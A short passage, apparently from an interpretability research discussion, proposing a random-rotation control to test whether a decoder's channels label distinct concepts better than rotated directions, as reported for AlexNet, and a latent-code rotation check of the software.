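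The control with rotated latent codes would take little work to adapt to the decoder. One would record the decoder's channels after their nonlinearity, multiply them by the same random rotation at every position, and repeat the labelling. If the original channels match many more distinct concepts than the rotated ones, as in AlexNet, labelling them as units is justified for that layer. Rotating the latent code instead, and adjusting the first layer to match, would check the software, because every channel's score should stay the same up to rounding error.
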